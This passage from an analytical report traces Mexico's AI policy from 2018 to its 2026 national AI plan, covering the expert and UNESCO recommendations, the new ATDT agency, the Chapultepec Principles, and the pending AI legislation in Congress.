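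Robles Belmont and Sued also object that the proposal would not give AI a strategy of its own. That may have been the proposal's most practical feature, because the next government had to write a digital strategy anyway and could include a chapter on AI. López Obrador's digital strategy, however, had left AI out.

By August 2024, Ricaurte and colleagues thought it was too early to judge ANIA's influence on policy or legislation. They valued its working groups for identifying priorities in each sector, but noted that the people most exposed to discrimination by AI systems were not represented. They had made much the same criticism of the 2020 agenda.

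### The experts' paper of August 2024

Ricaurte and her eight co-authors proposed a different basis for AI policy. The group included Mexico's nominees to the Global Partnership on AI and members of a feminist AI research network. They declared that they had no party affiliation and had received no funding for the paper, so the objection to the 2020 agenda's British funding did not apply to them.

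Ricaurte and colleagues called for a "sovereign" policy, meaning one that Mexican society defines according to its own interests, without foreign interference. The 2021 digital strategy had invoked sovereignty mainly against dependence on suppliers, but they used it to argue for more state activity on AI, including public investment in data centres and computing capacity. They differed most from ANIA's proposal on this point, at least as Robles Belmont and Sued read it.

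Their other condition was that human rights come first. They wanted an analysis of risks and harms before, during and after the use of an AI system, limits on its use by the police and the armed forces, and penalties strong enough to deter privacy violations. They also wanted people harmed by a system to be able to seek redress, and government agencies to disclose how they award AI contracts. They thought industry should take part in the discussions without dominating them, and that indigenous peoples, migrants, people with disabilities and platform workers should help make decisions from the start.

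That last demand would make a policy slower to write. Nine specialists wrote the paper itself, signed it in a personal capacity and presented it as a contribution to a wider public debate. They published it on 10 August 2024, less than two months before Claudia Sheinbaum succeeded López Obrador.

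## The lessons drawn, and the federal AI plan of 2026

Claudia Sheinbaum's government presented a national AI plan in April 2026, eighteen months into her term. By then three groups had published advice on how Mexico should make AI policy: two people who had worked on the 2018 strategy, a United Nations agency working with ANIA, and economists at the national university, UNAM. The new plan has more money and a stronger agency behind it than the 2018 strategy had, but no more legal force.

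### Five recommendations from two participants

Zapata and Gomez-Mont ended their 2020 article for Apolitical with five recommendations to other governments, to which they thought Mexico offered "a blueprint". Both had taken part in the work they were judging. They attributed the halt in federal digital work to "a shift in policy priorities" and did not ask whether a differently designed strategy would have survived it.

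They first advised governments to assess a country's starting point before writing a plan. Mexico did this through the consultants' 2018 report, which may have improved the strategy but could not make it last, because a new government can ignore its predecessor's assessment.

Mexico's experience casts the most doubt on the second recommendation, to form partnerships across sectors and keep participation open. The 2018 strategy had many partners and still lapsed. The partners kept working on AI through IA2030Mx, but none of them had the authority to direct a ministry.

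Their third recommendation was to involve other branches and levels of government so that the work would keep its momentum. This one has better support, partly because Mexico had barely followed it. Congress had no known role in the 2018 strategy, so the president could drop it on his own. C Minds' later progress in Jalisco also supports the recommendation, though few states could have taken over the federal work. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that 20 of Mexico's 32 states had no digital policy.

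Zapata and Gomez-Mont also wanted human rights and shared benefits at the centre of any AI strategy. Good reasons support this, but the Mexican case does not suggest that it makes a strategy last longer. The federal principles of November 2018 dealt with human rights, but they did not keep the rest of the work going.

Last, they called public and private funding critical. The 2018 strategy had no known budget, and as late as 2024 UNESCO found no line in the federal budget specifically for AI. But money alone was not enough, since the digital strategy office spent more in 2020 than in 2018 and produced no AI policy. A budget line might still have helped by forcing López Obrador's officials to cancel it openly.

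### UNESCO's advice on law and institutions

ANIA asked UNESCO for technical support in June 2023. Centro-i, a Mexican organisation, carried out the assessment under Elena Estavillo, and more than 250 people and organisations contributed, partly through 18 discussion groups. ANIA was campaigning for a national AI policy at the time, so it was unlikely to commission a study that found no need for one. The assessment made four main recommendations:

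- Map the AI ecosystem, meaning the organisations involved and how they affect one another, and devise ways to measure its performance.
- Build a legal framework from existing law, with changes only where strictly necessary. These would include updates to the data protection laws and rules on who is liable at each stage of an AI system's life.
- Design the institutions that will govern AI, after comparing the costs and difficulty of the alternatives.
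- Issue a national AI strategy as part of a wider digital strategy.

The mapping exercise resembles the benchmark that Zapata and Gomez-Mont recommended, and it has the same weakness. UNESCO's legal advice goes further, accepting self-regulation only when it is accompanied by binding principles, obligations and legal consequences. The November 2018 principles had none of these, and what happened to them supports UNESCO's position.

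UNESCO's assessment left the choice of institution open. The options included a new specialised body, perhaps with constitutional autonomy; an existing regulator such as IFT; a commission of ministries; and a coordinator within the executive. UNESCO wanted whichever one the government chose to have technical and managerial autonomy, the power to issue general rules, and a way for outside groups to take part in its decisions.

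The years after 2018 offer some support for autonomy, because an IFT commissioner kept working with the OECD's AI experts through the change of president. UNESCO had named IFT and INAI, the data protection authority, as institutions that Mexico could build on, but a constitutional reform of December 2024 provided for the abolition of both. Autonomy protects a body from a president acting alone, but not from a governing coalition with enough votes to amend the constitution.

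UNESCO made the most practical suggestion, which was to include a section on ethical AI in the national development plan that every president issues at the start of the term. This would avoid the late start that hurt the 2018 strategy, but it would not bind the next president, who writes a new plan.

### Continuity between presidents

UNAM economists Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026) argued in *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* that Mexico's structural weakness was the lack of an official, comprehensive AI strategy, together with a worrying lack of continuity in digital policy. They described federal administration as intermittent, restarting with every six-year term, and saw this as a substantial obstacle to the growth of AI. Brazil and Chile, by contrast, had national strategies and were updating them. Chile approved its latest update by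 decree in January 2025.

The study's diagnosis fits what happened to the 2018 strategy, but it describes a pattern without testing the cause. The study relies on published indices, which show Mexico doing well in AI research and adoption while it had no strategy. The length of the presidential term cannot be the whole explanation. Chilean presidents serve four years and cannot run for immediate re-election, so Chile changes president more often than Mexico.

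Mexico's digital strategy office survived the handover and gained powers, but this was not enough to preserve the AI strategy. AI policy returned under Sheinbaum without a change of party, since she and López Obrador both belong to Morena. The president's own priorities seem to have mattered more than the electoral calendar.

Mexico did fall behind other countries while it had no strategy. The readiness index that placed it 22nd covered only 35 countries at the time, according to UNESCO, and by 2023 all 13 countries then below Mexico had overtaken it.

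These three sets of lessons are not fully independent. UNESCO took its history of the 2018 work from Zapata and Gomez-Mont's article, and Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues drew on both the UNESCO assessment and the consultants' 2018 report.

### The new digital agency

The Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones (ATDT) has a much firmer legal basis than the office that ran the 2018 strategy. Congress created it in November 2024 by amending the organic law of the federal public administration, which sets out the ministries and their powers. A president would need Congress to abolish the agency.

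AI is only part of the agency's work. *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, the OECD's database entry on ANIA's proposal, gives ATDT's main objective as digitising procedures that people now complete in person. The agency could spend years on that work while neglecting AI, much as the digital strategy office did after 2018.

The budget research centre of the Chamber of Deputies (CEFP, 2025) calculated that federal money for information technology through ATDT would rise by 23.7% in real terms in 2026. But every action in ATDT's 2025–2030 programme depends on the budget approved each year, and the agency has no guaranteed fund to continue its AI work if priorities change.

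### The Chapultepec Principles

On 29 January 2026, ATDT and the federal science ministry, SECIHTI, presented the *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026), a declaration of ethics and good practice for AI. They launched it at a forum they had organised to open a national dialogue on AI. In their joint statement, SECIHTI and ATDT (2026) described it as a guiding framework for designing, introducing and evaluating AI systems. The science minister, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, said AI in government should extend rights, reduce inequality and improve access to essential services.

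The declaration contains ten principles, according to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). One makes humans responsible for every automated decision by a public body, and the declaration also calls for transparency about algorithms. Federal agencies had received similar guidance in November 2018. The new declaration is broader because it addresses AI throughout the country, but it is still guidance and has the same weakness that UNESCO identified in self-regulation without legal consequences.

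### What the 2026 plan contains

The government presented the Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA) in April, but it attracted little notice until early September. The legal scholar Pedro Salazar (2026) wrote in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* that the document had been available for months and gained relevance because the president decided it should.

The plan's central idea is technological sovereignty, which the government defines as a collective capacity to direct scientific innovation towards the public interest. The plan aims to avoid dependence on foreign corporations. López Obrador's digital strategy used the same term, but Sheinbaum's government applies it to AI and to public investment in computing. This is closer to what Ricaurte and her co-authors wanted.

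Aristegui Noticias lists the main projects:

- Coatlicue, a public supercomputer, has an investment of about 6,000 million pesos, roughly twice ATDT's entire budget for 2025.
- A data centre in Aguascalientes received 7 million dollars for modernisation, and the government is preparing a second site in Tulancingo.
- A public AI training centre enrolled a first intake of 10,000 students in free courses, through an alliance with 14 global technology companies.
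- An "AI factory" coordinates 100 experts who design software for public use. In its first year it completed or consolidated six priority projects.
- Ventanilla 24/7, an online assistant, uses language models to help people find federal procedures by describing what they need in everyday words.

The training alliance is in tension with the aim of sovereignty, since students may learn on products from the companies whose influence the government wants to limit. But it is a cheap way to teach many people quickly, and a government with few trainers of its own may have had no better option.

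Many of these projects were under way before April. To that extent, the plan collects existing work, and a future president could drop it and still keep projects such as the supercomputer.

Later reports suggest uneven progress. *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (SECIHTI and ATDT, 2026) reports that on 5 June the government set up Coatlicue's technical committee and announced that the machine would stand on the Zacatenco campus of the Instituto Politécnico Nacional, a public university in Mexico City. The plan had scheduled the first stone for that month. In October, *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones para mejorar servicios* (Aguilar Alcántara, 2026) reported that the AI factory had 20 specialists. That is a fifth of the advertised 100, though the larger figure may include experts whom the factory coordinates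 in other agencies.

### Whether the plan builds on 2018

Aristegui Noticias, in its account of the plan, presents the January principles as the starting point and does not mention the 2018 strategy. Federal officials could have known about that strategy. According to slides from a 2025 forum, posted on SECIHTI's website, Mexico launched Latin America's first AI strategy in 2018 but no longer has one.

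On 15 October, the columnist José Reyez wrote in Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) that Mexico was publishing its first national AI strategy, which he thought came late and promised too much. He probably meant the PNIA, which seems to have been the only federal AI plan under discussion that autumn. This is not certain, because he described the strategy as new and the government had presented the PNIA six months earlier.

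If he did mean the PNIA, "first" is wrong, because the 2018 strategy came eight years earlier. The officials of 2018 regarded an official national policy as something still to come, which could justify the word, but the PNIA is not binding either.

### How the plan compares with the 2018 strategy

Salazar praised the plan as well structured, attentive to ethics and law, and realistic because it starts from infrastructure and skills that Mexico already has. He thought it could be the basis for future regulation. He also pointed out that it provides no means of implementation. He described it as an agenda from what amounts to a ministry, not a law or presidential decree, and said it would have to take another form before it could bind anyone.

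| | 2018 AI strategy | 2026 AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None |
| Responsible body | Digital strategy office, under a regulation the president could rewrite | ATDT, under a statute only Congress can change |
| Money | No known budget | About 6,000 million pesos for Coatlicue and 7 million dollars for a data centre |
| Time left in the presidential term | Less than nine months | About four and a half years |
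| Role of Congress | None known | Has not adopted the plan; considers separate bills |
| Outside groups | Promised seats on the AI Sub-commission; founded IA2030Mx | 14 technology companies support training |

The time left in the term may matter most. Sheinbaum's officials have until the end of September 2030 to build things that a successor would find hard to abandon. Physical infrastructure helps but does not guarantee that a program will last, as the end of México Conectado shows.

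The plan looks weakest in its support outside the executive branch. It came from a federal agency, and no opposition party seems to have a stake in it. Aristegui Noticias mentions no council with seats for universities or civil society. Such seats would probably not save the plan from a hostile president, but they could give outside groups a reason to continue the work without the government.

### Criticism of the government's coordination

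On 22 September, about two weeks after the plan became widely known, specialists were still warning that Mexico had no national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI, according to *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026), an EFE news agency story published by ABC Color. Either they had not heard of the plan or they did not consider it a strategy.

The criticism continued in November, when specialists said in Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026) that the government's efforts were scattered and lacked transparency, vision and coordination, and that the bills in Congress had not produced a coherent policy. The complaint about coordination has some basis. ATDT wrote the plan but shares the work on the principles and the supercomputer with SECIHTI, and the plan has no mechanism for making other ministries take part.

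Critics have also cited a comparison by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, though it is weaker evidence against the plan. El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reported that Mexico scored 35 out of 100 for policy capacity, the lowest of ten middle-income and developing countries. Brazil scored 88 and India 96. CIGI concluded that such countries now have more trouble carrying out AI policies than adopting them.

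But the figures come from an index published in 2025, before the plan existed. The policy component also measures a government's vision and commitment, so Mexico's low score probably reflects the missing strategy at least as much as poor execution. Mexico did far better on the International Monetary Fund's broader measure of economic readiness for AI, where it ranked second of the ten, just behind Thailand.

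### AI legislation in Congress

Congress could give AI policy the legal force that the plan lacks. Bills have circulated in both houses, and Salazar notes that federal and state legislators have passed some narrower reforms. In February 2026, a Morena senator proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Law (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026). By July, according to El Economista, Mexico was regulating AI sector by sector and had postponed a general law.

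The president has not committed to a particular bill. On 14 September she said that regulation should go through a national debate, according to Tribuna's *Claudia Sheinbaum plantea debate nacional para regular el uso de la IA* (2026). Uribe's *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (2026) reported that ten days later she asked experts and citizens to join in and opposed a ban on AI. Between those two statements, ABC Color reported that Congress was moving towards a general law by the end of the year, which left little time for a national debate.

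A general law in Mexico applies to states and municipalities as well as the federal government, so it would partly follow Zapata and Gomez-Mont's advice to involve other levels of government. It would not necessarily keep the plan in place, because legislators could regulate how people and companies use AI without requiring any government to maintain or fund a national strategy.

No general AI law had passed by late November. On 18 November López-Portillo (2026) wrote in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?* that such a law should protect citizens' rights, assign responsibilities, close legal gaps and encourage innovation without making the country technologically dependent. Six days later the Academia Mexicana de la Comunicación, a professional body, announced 58 proposals on an AI bill in the Senate, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026).
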